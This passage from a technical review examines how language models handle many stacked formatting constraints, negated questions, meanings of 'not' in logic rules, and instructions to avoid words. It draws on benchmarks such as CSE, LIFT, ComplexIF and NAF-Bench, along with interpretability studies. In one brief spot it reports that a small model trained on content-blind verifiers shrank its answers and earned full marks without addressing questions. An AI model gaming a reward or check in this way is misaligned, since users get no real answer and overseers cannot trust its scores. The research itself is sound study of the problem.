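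The effect of unequal constraints depends on which ones appear together. Suppose half of the constraints have a pass rate of 90 percent and the other half 10 percent. If every item contains four easy and four hard constraints, a model almost never meets all eight. If half of the items contain only easy constraints, it passes 43 percent of those and more than 20 percent of all items. When each constraint is chosen independently at random, favourable and unfavourable mixtures balance out, and the overall pass rate is the average rate to the eighth power. Unequal constraints therefore close the gap only if easy ones tend to appear in the same items. The check for conflicts may cause some of this clustering, because it removes 82 percent of eight-constraint combinations, and not at random.

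Correlated failures explain more of it. For 601 pairs of constraints, Vasileva calculated a correlation coefficient φ, which is 0 when the outcomes are independent and 1 when the two constraints always pass or fail together. The average was 0.067, and for 54 percent of pairs it was within 0.05 of zero. If a model meets each of two constraints with probability *p*, then

*P*(both met) = *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

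At *p* = 0.407, the average correlation raises the chance of meeting both constraints in a pair from 16.6 to 18.2 percent. The change is small, but eight constraints form 28 pairs. If every pair has a correlation of 0.067, the estimate for the 15 models rises from 1.5 to about 2.7 percent in a beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe correlated yes-or-no outcomes.

That is still only half the observed rate. Responses without answer markers probably account for some of the rest, because scoring the reasoning along with the answer can make many constraints fail at once. Vasileva took the median across models for each pair, which hides strong correlations that occur in only a few models.

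The results for individual models show the same thing. Claude 4.7 Opus met 80.2 percent of constraints on five-constraint items, so the product rule predicts that it would meet all five on 33 percent of them. Since its half-point was 6, it must have passed at least 50 percent. For GPT-5.5 on six-constraint items, the rule predicts 40 percent, but the model also passed at least half. Most pairs of constraints can fairly be called "nearly independent", but the small correlations add up, and the product rule's predictions are too low for the strongest models.

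Vasileva reports that models beat the independence prediction by 26 percentage points at one constraint and by about 1 point at twelve, but these differences are not a clean measure of correlation. With one constraint there is nothing to multiply, so the difference should be zero. The prediction seems to use pass rates averaged over all constraint counts, which are too low for items with few constraints.

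Other tests come closer to the simple rule. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o, an older model, received ten formatting instructions at once. It followed each instruction with probability 0.85 and all ten in 21 percent of answers, close to the 20 percent that the simple rule predicts (0.85¹⁰).

In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) spread one to three constraints over conversations of four to ten user turns. They kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had met all its constraints in at least one of eight tries, so every task had a known solution. Pass rates exceeded the product rule's prediction by 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three, which Xu and colleagues attribute to some tasks being easier overall. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning on, passed only 48.4 percent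 of tasks. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate from 22.3 to 37.6 percent. Conversation length had no detectable effect.

Constraints can interfere with each other even when their outcomes are only weakly correlated. In the CSE, the per-constraint rate fell from about 72 percent to 29 as the number of constraints grew. The coefficient φ compares outcomes at a fixed number of constraints, so it doesn't measure how adding constraints makes all of them harder.

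Vasileva also infers that choosing compatible constraints would not help, because almost no pair had a negative φ, but this gets the sign backwards. A negative φ would mean that responses meeting one constraint tend to break the other, while a positive φ means that the two tend to be met or broken together. A required sentence count and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, had a φ of 0.50 because one extra sentence breaks both.

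### Which constraints fail first

Pass rates fell from baseline about twice as fast for constraints on the structure or order of the whole text as for constraints on particular words or letters. The table compares the pass rate for a constraint on its own with the average over items of every length.

| Constraint | Alone | Average, 1 to 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
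| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Each sentence starts with the last word of the previous one | 86% | 30% |
| No word used twice | 47% | 28% |
| Required words | 98% | 80% |
| No digits | 99% | 83% |
| One banned word | 98% | 90% |
| One banned letter | 47% | 51% |

Vasileva attributes the difference to how long a model has to keep track of a constraint. A model can include a required word once and be done, but every new sentence changes the sentence count. The evidence comes from partial-credit scores, where an answer with 48 words instead of 50 fails but still gets about 0.96. Constraints with high partial scores and low pass rates tended to degrade fastest, which Vasileva takes as a sign that the models understood them but could not follow them throughout the answer.

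This is plausible for counting, but it doesn't fit the results for the banned letter. A model has to avoid the letter in every word, and the partial score was 49 points above the pass rate, yet the pass rate hardly changed as constraints were added. When the letter did appear in the text itself, 71 percent of the violations came in the first fifth of the response. Partial scores also depend on the type of constraint, because an all-or-nothing task such as reproducing a set of relations in JSON leaves little room for partial credit.

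### When the constraints contradict each other

The CSE also has 444 deliberately impossible items. One bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". As expected, no model met every constraint on any of these items, but the answers show which constraint each model broke.

When required words conflicted with a letter ban, models kept the words in 73 to 100 percent of cases and the ban in at most 7 percent. When the prompt both banned digits and required numbers written as digits, they obeyed the ban in 84 to 91 percent of cases and almost never supplied the numbers. Vasileva describes these results as two rules: concrete inclusion beats abstract avoidance, and prohibition beats requirement. The rules favor opposite outcomes, so neither helps much in predicting how models will handle a new conflict. A simpler reading is that models kept whichever constraint was easier to meet in ordinary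 prose.

Adding two to six compatible constraints did not change which instruction models followed when a banned letter conflicted with required words. When many constraints could not all be met, models mostly obeyed the bans on a word and on digits but missed the exact word or character counts. The verifiers give no credit for pointing out the contradiction, although a user would probably want to know about it.

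### Plans, corrections and retries

A plan should help if disorganised writing caused the failures. Vasileva told Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan before writing and compared the results with a control that had the same token allowance but no plan. The fitted curves for both groups give the same per-constraint rate, 64 percent, at eight constraints. Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the planning instruction every time, so the lack of improvement isn't due to their ignoring it.

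Asking the same models to check and revise their answers raised the rate at which they met all constraints by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude. Some of DeepSeek's gain may have come from the extra output, given how much the token limit affected that model.

GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick got five attempts at each item, and an item counted as passed if any attempt met all its constraints. If a model passes each attempt with probability *q* and the attempts are independent, it passes the item with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵. A 30 percent pass rate would therefore rise to 83 percent, a gain of 53 points. The largest observed gains were only 22 to 24 points. The five answers to an item almost always had different wording, but the models kept failing the same items.

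One likely reason is that a model can be almost unable to meet certain constraints. Grok 4.1, which was not in this experiment, had pass rates near zero on seven of the 36 types even when they appeared alone. About 86% of random eight-constraint sets include at least one of those types, and more attempts at such an item will rarely produce a pass.

According to Vasileva, correction and retries each let a model handle one or two more constraints. Retries are useful in practice only if a program can tell which attempt was right. A company can do this if it has verifiers for all its constraints, but verifiers can't check whether a message is polite.

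### How many rules can a model hold?

Kutomanov objects to measuring load with constraints like those in the CSE. They all apply to one text, so each new constraint narrows the answers that can satisfy the others. When the pass rate falls, nobody can tell how much is due to a limit of the model and how much to the task becoming harder.

To separate the two, Kutomanov used rules such as "lake -> stone", meaning the model must replace every "lake" in a text with "stone". The text is a meaningless sequence of short nouns. No rule targets a word that another rule inserts, so adding a rule doesn't change what the others require. A program computes the right answer and checks each replacement separately.

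Kutomanov tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024 that does not reason before it answers. Across 2,958 requests, the model had to make 642,430 replacements. Each request had 1 to 256 rules and a text of 20 to 10,240 words. Kutomanov defines instruction capacity as the number of rules at which the model still gets a chosen share of replacements right. At 95 percent, capacity was about 37 or 38 rules, but it fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

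The number of rules alone does not describe the load. With eight rules, the model made about half of the replacements correctly with eight different words and nearly all of them with 64, even though the text was longer. Kutomanov also found that longer texts lowered accuracy, so the capacity of 37 rules does not apply to every prompt.

If GPT-4o mini followed each of 37 rules 95 percent of the time, only 15 percent of its answers would be entirely correct, assuming that each rule applied once and the errors were independent. The same arithmetic helps to explain a result that Kutomanov cites from Eliav, who gave five models lists of 10 to 160 ordinary rules. With 80 rules, almost no answer followed them all, whatever format the list was in. Even at 95 percent per rule, fewer than 2 percent of answers would follow all 80.

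Replacing words is very different from what most users ask for. The method would allow a fair comparison between models, but so far the only results are for one small model from 2024, and they can't be generalized to frontier models.

### Following constraints while solving another problem

The CSE's constraints compete with each other, but in practice constraints also compete with the main task. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, March 2026) studied this with the small reasoning model o4-mini and two models without a separate reasoning stage, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Mittal took 90 prompts from IFEval, an older suite of machine-checkable instructions such as writing an essay in capital letters, and added an unrelated task, such as a trivia question, a school mathematics problem from GSM8K or an article to summarise.

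When given only the constraints, the models met 86 to 89 percent of them. Adding another task lowered the rate by 1 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Compliance fell most for constraints on how the answer should end. DeepSeek's pass rate for ending with a given phrase fell by 50 points when it also had to solve one mathematics problem, though this result rests on only six prompts. Compliance with bans on commas or certain words fell little.

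Some of these failures may be reasonable readings of ambiguous prompts. One prompt asked DeepSeek to rewrite a sentence without commas in the response and then added a problem about baseball teams. The rewritten sentence had no commas, but the solution did. A person might also have taken the ban to apply only to the sentence. Other cases are less ambiguous. One prompt said that no words should follow "Peace!", but o4-mini ended a rap with it and then added a summary of a news article.

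Mittal also tried putting the constraint first, under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", and ending the prompt with a reminder to follow all instructions. Pass rates rose to between 90 and 100 percent. But this version dropped the original writing task and kept only the constraint and the added task, so the answers were much shorter. When the added task was a trivia question, they averaged 248 tokens instead of 558. The reminder may help, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

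The study's most striking figure, a fall in o4-mini's GSM8K accuracy from 93 to 27 percent under a formatting constraint, is based on two numbers that are not comparable. The 93 percent is an average over trivia, multiple-choice questions and single mathematics problems without a constraint, while the 27 percent is for three mathematics problems in one prompt with a constraint. With a constraint, accuracy was 86 percent for one problem and 54 percent for five, twice as high as for three. The study has no result for three problems without a constraint. Answers were also limited to 2,048 tokens, which for o4-mini included its reasoning, so some may have been cut off. A formatting constraint may well make mathematics harder, but these numbers don't show by how much.

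In a separate experiment, Mittal stacked up to five constraints, with zero, one or three mathematics problems in the same prompt:

| Model | 1 constraint | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 93.3% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% | 92.5% | 80.6% | 47.5% |

Each rate is the share of about 60 answers that met every constraint, and this small sample may explain why DeepSeek did better with three constraints than with two. Adding three mathematics problems lowered the rate by 11 to 18 points. The reminder had no consistent effect here, with changes ranging from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20 in groups of ten prompts.

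Mittal also found that word counts and bullet-point counts do seem to interfere with each other. When a prompt set both, all three models did 15 to 22 points worse than on the average pair of constraints. Both constraints affect how much text fits into the answer, so meeting one can make it harder to meet the other.

### Constraints on one part of an answer

The comma example depends on scope, meaning which part of the answer a constraint covers. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) makes scope explicit in a test suite from October 2026. The model gets a topic and an outline and must write a document in which each constraint applies to one section. In an example about ice hockey championships, the history section must be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times, and the other sections have their own constraints.

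Unlike the CSE, LIFT also checks whether the document covers what the user asked for. Without that check, very poor writing can pass. In one CSE item, the word counts of seven sentences had to form a palindrome, with the first matching the last, the second matching the sixth and so on. Claude 4.7 Opus counted and revised but missed two of the three pairs by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

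Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models, including some newer than those in the CSE. LIFT's scores are weighted averages of individual checks, with 10 percent of the weight on following the outline and 90 percent on everything else, so they are not comparable with pass rates that require a response to meet every constraint.

| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
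|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strongest models handled dozens of constraints well when each applied to one section. On short documents, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.97 with the fewest constraints to 0.93 with the most, while GPT-5 nano's fell from 0.71 to 0.47. When a section's own number of constraints stayed the same, each step up in the number elsewhere in the document lowered that section's score by about 1.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 5.5 percent for GPT-5 nano. For someone writing a prompt, this suggests attaching constraints to particular sections where possible.

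Nearly every large model scored lower on global constraints, which apply to the whole document, although there were far fewer of them. This remained true for most models when Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer. Global constraints may be harder because they all have to hold in the same text, but some may also conflict with each other, since LIFT has no general check for conflicts. Oddly, GPT-5 nano matched GPT-5.5 and beat GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks.

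The judge used for the content checks is another weakness. People labelled 305 of its decisions and considered 78 of the answers inadequate, but the judge had accepted 45 of these, so the content scores are probably too high.

None of these stacking studies tested GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2. Under the product rule, a small rise in *p* has a large effect when there are many constraints, so better models can improve quickly. Developers can train a model for this by rewarding answers that pass verifiers, but Goldstein and colleagues found a risk. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on IFTrain, a set of tasks whose verifiers ignore content. During training, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and some answers that earned full marks did not address the question. With LIFT's own training tasks, which also reward content, the median stayed above 380 words. The model trained on LIFT's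 tasks gained less than one percentage point on two other suites, so even this training did little for other kinds of constraints.

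## Negated questions and statements

Negating a statement reverses whether it is true or false. An instruction such as "do not mention refunds" instead uses "not" to prohibit something, and that use has its own tests.

English can express negation with a separate word, as in "The seal is not broken", or with a prefix, as in "The seal is unbroken". A prefix sometimes means more than "not", since a person who is not happy isn't necessarily unhappy. In tests of inference, a negation can also reverse the right answer to a question. Given that Savir must be at the party, the answer to "Is it true that Savir will probably be at the party?" is yes. Given the same premise, the answer to "Is it false that Savir will probably be at the party?" is no.

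### Early findings on negation and model size

Early language models often completed sentences as if the word "not" were missing. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes tests from 2020 in which models were more likely to complete "A robin is not a" with "bird" than with a correct word.

Larger models could do worse on negated prompts. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, reversed the instructions for nine datasets, for example by asking for an incorrect answer instead of a correct one. Larger versions of GPT-3 scored higher on the original instructions and lower on the reversed ones. The average of the two scores stayed near 50 percent, as it would if a model treated both instructions as the same. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports a similar pattern for questions such as "A beagle is not a type of _____?", with "dog" and "pigeon"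 as the options. Small models scored near chance, and many larger ones scored below it.

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explain how a better-informed model can score worse. Suppose that a model knows the answer to the original two-option question with probability *q* and takes the negation into account with probability *u*. When it overlooks the negation, it picks the answer to the original question, which is now wrong. In a simplified form of their account,

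*P*(correct) = *uq* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *q*)

If a model never recognises the negation in two-choice questions, raising its accuracy on the ordinary versions from 60 to 90 percent lowers its score on the negated ones from 40 to 10 percent. If it then starts to recognise the negation 90 percent of the time, the score rises to 82 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that knowledge grew steadily with model size, while the ability to tell negated questions from ordinary ones appeared fairly suddenly, so scores could fall and then rise as models grew. When the prompt included worked examples with reasoning, scores rose with size in all four model families they tested.

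Those models are now obsolete, and the inverse trend does not predict how current ones handle negation. In the newer benchmark described next, the larger versions of Google's Gemma 3 handled negation better than the smaller ones.

### A benchmark of paired questions

A wrong answer to a negated question can mean that the model missed the negation or that it didn't know the facts. At Seoul National University, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, separated the two by giving models each question with and without a negation. Their study, from October 2026, uses questions from six existing benchmarks. Two of these test factual knowledge, two test reasoning and two use pictures. A program added the negation in four forms:

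- What is **not** the capital of India?
- What **isn't** the capital of India?
- What is **never** the capital of India?
- What is **by no means** the capital of India?

The program produced 126,756 pairs, of which 105,048 passed a quality check. Yoon and colleagues set aside about half for the final test. Their main measure, the answer-change rate, is how often a model changes its answer when a question it first answered correctly is negated. For example, a model might answer "New Delhi" to the original question and "Mumbai" to the negated one.

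| Model | Correct on original questions | Answer changed | Answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 71.1% |

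The models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases. When they changed it, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. OLMo and Llama were tested on only the four text benchmarks, so their averages are not quite comparable with those of the other models.

The averages weight each benchmark equally, although SynthWorlds supplied only 840 of the 105,048 pairs. Both commercial models had their lowest answer-change rates on SynthWorlds. Without it, GPT-5.6 Luna's average would rise to 51.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 5's to 65.3 percent, so the small benchmark does not explain the result. More seriously, Yoon and colleagues don't state whether the models reasoned before answering. Neither commercial model was its company's strongest, and their rates may not hold at a high reasoning setting.

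### Is the question a slip?

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, because people rarely want the name of just any city other than Madrid. A helpful reader may assume the "not" is a typo and answer "Madrid". If models do the same, giving the same answer with and without the "not" is a reasonable guess about what the user meant.

The quality check does not rule this out. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna check that each question was grammatical, that the negation was clear and that it applied to the whole original question. But they instructed it not to fail a question merely for being unusual in conversation. Most of the rejected questions used "never", which can introduce a meaning about time. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 240 questions by the same criteria. The study gives no figures for how people answer the questions, so we don't know how often a person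 would also reply "Madrid". The scoring makes no allowance for this reading, so a model that pointed out the apparent slip and then gave the original answer would probably get no credit.

GPT-5.6 Luna also judged the answers, including its own. This is less of a concern because its judgments of repetition matched the human majority in 98 percent of sampled cases, although the sample contained only answers from Gemma 3 12B.

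Separate results for "by no means" would help test the slip explanation, because few people would type that phrase by accident, but the main averages combine all four forms. Models also fail on more natural sentences where the negation is clearly not a slip, which is some evidence against that explanation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models incomplete sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and compared the scores the models gave to a right and a wrong continuation. The models preferred the right one in 92 to 97 percent of the sentences without a negation, but in only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones.

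Small models therefore have trouble with negation itself. The paired questions show how often GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 depart from the literal request, but not whether the models missed the negation or read the request charitably.

### How a "not" changes the answer

Yoon and colleagues also studied the internal workings of four open models: Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A model processes a prompt in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens, and neurons then transform the information at each token. The scores for the first word of the answer come from the last token of the prompt. The researchers ran the models on pairs of questions, copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how much the answer changed.

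Their most detailed results are for Gemma 3 12B. For a question like "What is not the capital of Spain?", they propose the following steps:

1. In early layers, attention heads carry information about "not" to words such as "the capital of", which determine the kind of answer. Middle layers pass it on to the last token. There it causes a similar shift in the internal values whatever the question is.
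2. Some heads then pay less attention to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
3. Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of". This keeps the answer in the right category, so the model still names a city.
4. Certain neurons favour a particular alternative in that category, such as "Paris". They tend to favour the same few candidates whichever answer the model has to avoid.

To test the first step, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the average shift from the last token. This restored the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of the cases where Gemma 3 12B had changed its answer. The effect was much weaker in Qwen, and in Llama it was absent at the layer chosen for the main comparison. The neurons in the fourth step favour the alternative only relative to "Madrid". Doubling their response to the negation made "Madrid" much less likely and the alternative slightly less likely.

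The same process occurs when the model fails, but more weakly. When the model succeeded, one of the heads from the second step cut the share of its attention on words like "Spain" from 36 to 9 percent. When it failed and repeated its answer, the share fell only from 38 to 17 percent. Doubling the neurons' response changed the answer in about 41 percent of failed cases, so the weakness is at least part of the cause.

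This would also explain why confident answers are harder to change. Suppose "Madrid" scores 3 points higher than "Paris" before the negation, and "not" shifts the difference by 4 points toward "Paris". "Paris" then leads by 1. If "Madrid" had started 6 points ahead, it would still lead by 2, making it about seven times as likely as "Paris" at a temperature of 1. Across the six open models in the benchmark, repetition became more common as confidence in the original answer rose, but this is only an association. When the researchers measured how much the heads from the second step supported the original answer, they did not find stronger support in the failed cases.

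A model's preference for a particular answer can also cause errors on negated questions. A model that tends to say "Paris" whenever someone asks what is not a capital will have more trouble when the question is about France. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53 percent of cases when the original answer differed from its usual reply to negated questions of that type, and in 34 percent when the two were the same. Part of this difference may come from the method, because an answer the model often repeats can become its usual reply simply by being repeated.

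Yoon and colleagues used their account to design a training method. It amplifies the change that "not" already makes to the model's scores until another answer scores highest, by a larger margin where the model was more confident. After training on one of the factual benchmarks, Gemma 3 12B's answer-change rate on the other five rose from 47 to 85 percent, with almost no loss on general tests. Ordinary training on sample alternatives raised the rate just as much, but the model then kept repeating the same few answers.

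Zhou and colleagues agree that "not" affects the model internally even when the answer is wrong. In 95 to 98 percent of their sentence pairs, it moved the scores in the right direction. But they attribute the failures to a separate shortcut in later layers, where attention heads promote words associated with the topic, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When they blocked attention to earlier words from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64 and 69 percent. They chose the best layer for each model using the same sentences, so these gains are probably overstated.

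Researchers also differ on how a model arrives at an alternative. One group studied Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in detail and argues that models mainly construct a meaning for the whole negated phrase, so that "not a gas" promotes "solid", and rely less on suppressing "gas". They found that the models promoted words related to the negated phrase in more than 80 percent of examples and suppressed words related to the original phrase in more than 30 percent. This comparison is biased towards construction, because far more words fit "not in Asia" than fit "Asia". The two accounts are partly compatible, and neither has been tested on the internals of a frontier model.

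### Negation with "probably" and "might"

Negation is harder to interpret when the statement is uncertain. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (July 2026), Hasan, Greff and Grissom gave 29 models 14,320 short prompts with words like "must", "probably" and "might". The models had to answer yes or no, with reasoning switched off where possible.

Some models answered yes to almost every question, which can produce a respectable average accuracy. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculated accuracy separately for questions where the right answer was yes and where it was no, and reported the lower figure. On this measure, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0 and random guessing scores 50 percent. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50 percent. Gemma 4 31B led with 67.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.0 percent.

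These scores understate what the best models can do, because part of the answer key is doubtful. For example, one premise is "Savir might be at the party". It doesn't follow that he will probably be there, so the key gives "no" for "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" When the question starts with "Is it false that" instead, the key reverses the answer to "yes". But the premise doesn't show that the statement is false either, because it leaves open how likely he is to be there. A careful reader who has to choose might answer "no" to both questions.

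The problem disappears if the question is "Is it invalid to conclude that...?", where "yes" is clearly right. Gemma 4 31B scored about 100 percent on the "valid" and "invalid" questions and 85 percent on the "true" and "false" ones. Without the negated questions, Gemma's lower score would be 97.7 percent and Claude Opus 4.7's would be 87.0 percent. Many weaker models still favoured one answer on the questions without negation, so the doubtful answer key doesn't explain their results.

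Hasan and colleagues also compared "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?", and "invalid" with "not valid". Both wordings had the same right answers, but average accuracy fell from 52.3 percent with the prefix "in-" to 33.6 percent with "not". Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78.1 to 20.8 percent, while its share of "yes" answers rose from 10 to 66 percent.

The likely reason is that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, as "Isn't it correct that...?" does. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. A person might also answer "yes", so the drop is poor evidence that the model fails to understand "not". It does show that "incorrect" is the safer word in a prompt.

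### When "not" has more than one meaning

Even a clear "not" can have several defined meanings when information is missing. Suppose a timetable lists no flight to Oslo on Sunday. If the timetable is complete, there is no such flight, but if it may be incomplete, there could still be one. Logicians call the first reading the closed-world assumption, and whether it applies affects how a system should answer questions from a database or a rulebook.

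Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested in September 2026 whether models can follow a stated meaning of "not". Their test suite, NAF-Bench, uses four meanings from logic programming. All four treat a fact that no rule or entry supports as false, so they would agree that there is no flight to Oslo. They can differ when rules depend on each other in a circle. Here is a small example:

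> Ana attends if Ben does not attend. Ben attends if Ana does not attend.

There are two consistent outcomes, one in which only Ana attends and one in which only Ben does. Whether Ana attends depends on the meaning in force:

| Stated meaning | Does Ana attend? |
|---|---|
| Credulous: accept what holds in at least one consistent outcome | Yes |
| Skeptical: accept only what holds in every consistent outcome | No |
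| Well-founded: leave open what the facts do not settle | Undefined |
| Negation as failure: treat a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails | Cannot be determined, because the attempt never ends |

Bao and colleagues generated 120 longer sets of rules and used logic software to compute the right answer under each meaning. The models could write out their working before answering.

| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | Negation as failure |
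|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72% | 64% | 31% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 67% | 36% | 31% |

The small reasoning model o4-mini usually recognised that a circle of rules was undefined, but sometimes treated it as false in the next step. Some of the weaker models' correct answers were accidental. Under the skeptical meaning, a statement is true if it holds in every consistent outcome, so any statement counts as true when the rules allow no consistent outcome. Llama 3 8B answered 25 of 30 such questions correctly under this meaning, but never noted that no consistent outcome existed. Under the credulous meaning, it answered only 2 of the same 30 correctly.

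The three open models are old. A newer one, Gemma 4 31B, did much better on a separate, more varied set of problems, scoring between 78 and 100 percent depending on the meaning. The two commercial models had perfect scores, but Bao and colleagues tested them only on artificial rules of a single size. Shuffling the rules hardly affected the commercial models, while the three open models changed their answers in more than half of the cases.

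When the prompt did not specify a meaning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on all 120 problems. They answered "yes" if the conclusion held in every consistent outcome, and "cannot be determined" if it held in only some of them or there were none. This policy is sensible, but it matches none of the four meanings, so anyone whose rulebook depends on one of them should state it in the prompt.

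## Instructions about what not to do

A model can obey a prohibition, such as "Do not mention refunds", and still misread negated sentences. When Yoon and colleagues negated questions, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, repeated its original answer 61 percent of the time. But in a word game that bans certain words, it broke no rules in 91 percent of its answers.

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes OpenHermes chat models with prompts that included an instruction to avoid a topic. When a user asked about it directly, the models sometimes answered the question, then apologised and correctly said that they were not allowed to discuss it.

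A ban can also be easy to obey. Most replies about a broken kettle don't mention Paris, so a model that ignores the instruction "Do not mention Paris" will usually pass. To interpret the result, a tester needs to know how often the word appears without the ban.

### Can naming a word make it more likely?

Some researchers suspect that banning a word can backfire on language models because the ban puts the word in the prompt. People have a similar problem when they try not to think of a white bear and often think of one. The OpenHermes models raised a topic slightly more often when the prompt told them to avoid it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports a rebound in several small and mid-sized open models when distracting text came after the ban. Its main measure is the largest rebound across different amounts of text, so it doesn't show how strong the effect usually is.

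*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal values. Recovery was easiest after a plain mention of the concept, harder after a ban on it and much harder when the prompt did not mention it. A ban therefore backfires compared with not mentioning the concept, but the results did not consistently support the stronger claim that a ban activates the concept more than a plain mention does.

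Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how strongly a model leans towards a word before any ban. This "semantic pressure" is the probability that the word would be the first word of the answer:

*P*₀ = Σᵥ *P*(*v*) × *P*(word ends | *v*)

The sum runs over versions of the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". The second factor excludes longer words, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". If a model would answer "Paris" nine times in ten without a ban, *P*₀ is 0.9.

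Rana tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 2,500 prompts with a clear one-word answer, such as "Spill the ___". The model had to reply with exactly one word, and each prompt banned the expected word by name. The model answered each prompt 16 times.

| *P*₀ before the ban | Prompts | Answers that used the banned word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
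| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% |

Backfiring accounts for only a minority of these failures. In the top group, where the model would have used the word at least 80 percent of the time without the ban, Rana's averages imply that the ban lowered the word's probability by about 56 percentage points. In the bottom group, the ban raised the probability by about one point or less, because large increases on a few prompts cancelled out small decreases on the rest.

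Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the banned word. The ban made the word more likely in 27 percent of the 624 failures. In 40 percent, it made the word less likely by more than 10 percentage points, but not by enough to prevent the failure. In the remaining third, it made little difference. The ban also made the word more likely in 13 percent of the successes, so it had the wrong effect, though sometimes a tiny one, on about one prompt in six overall.

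### What happens inside the model

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and the banned word became a likely answer only in the last six. In those layers, the neurons raised the word's score and attention lowered it. On prompts in the top group, the last layer's neurons added 9.7 points and attention subtracted 1.2 when the model obeyed, compared with 12.4 and 0.8 when it failed. The net increase was about 3 points larger when the model failed, which would make the word more than 20 times as likely relative to any other word whose score stayed the same.

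Rana also copied internal values from runs without the ban into runs with it. When the model had obeyed, this made the banned word more likely, by up to 38 percentage points, so the late layers carried the effect of the ban. When the model had failed, the same change made the word less likely, by up to 15 points. This is evidence of backfiring, but the experiment sampled equally from all five groups in the table, so it overrepresented failures at low pressure, where backfiring was most common.

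The model's attention to the banned word exceeded its attention to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures. Rana obtained these figures after correcting errors in the paper's first version and rerunning every experiment, so the earlier figures are no longer reliable.

Rana advises against naming the forbidden word and suggests a broader ban, such as "Do not mention any cities". But every ban in the experiment named the word, so the advice is untested.

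### Asking, blocking and suppressing

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on a card, and other players try to guess it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, used 194 Italian cards to compare three ways of enforcing a ban:

- **Asking:** the prompt lists the forbidden words and also bans words with the same root.
- **Blocking:** software prevents the model from generating the forbidden words, a technique that can also enforce output formats. One version blocks matching tokens from the start, and the other waits for a forbidden word to appear, goes back and makes the model choose again.
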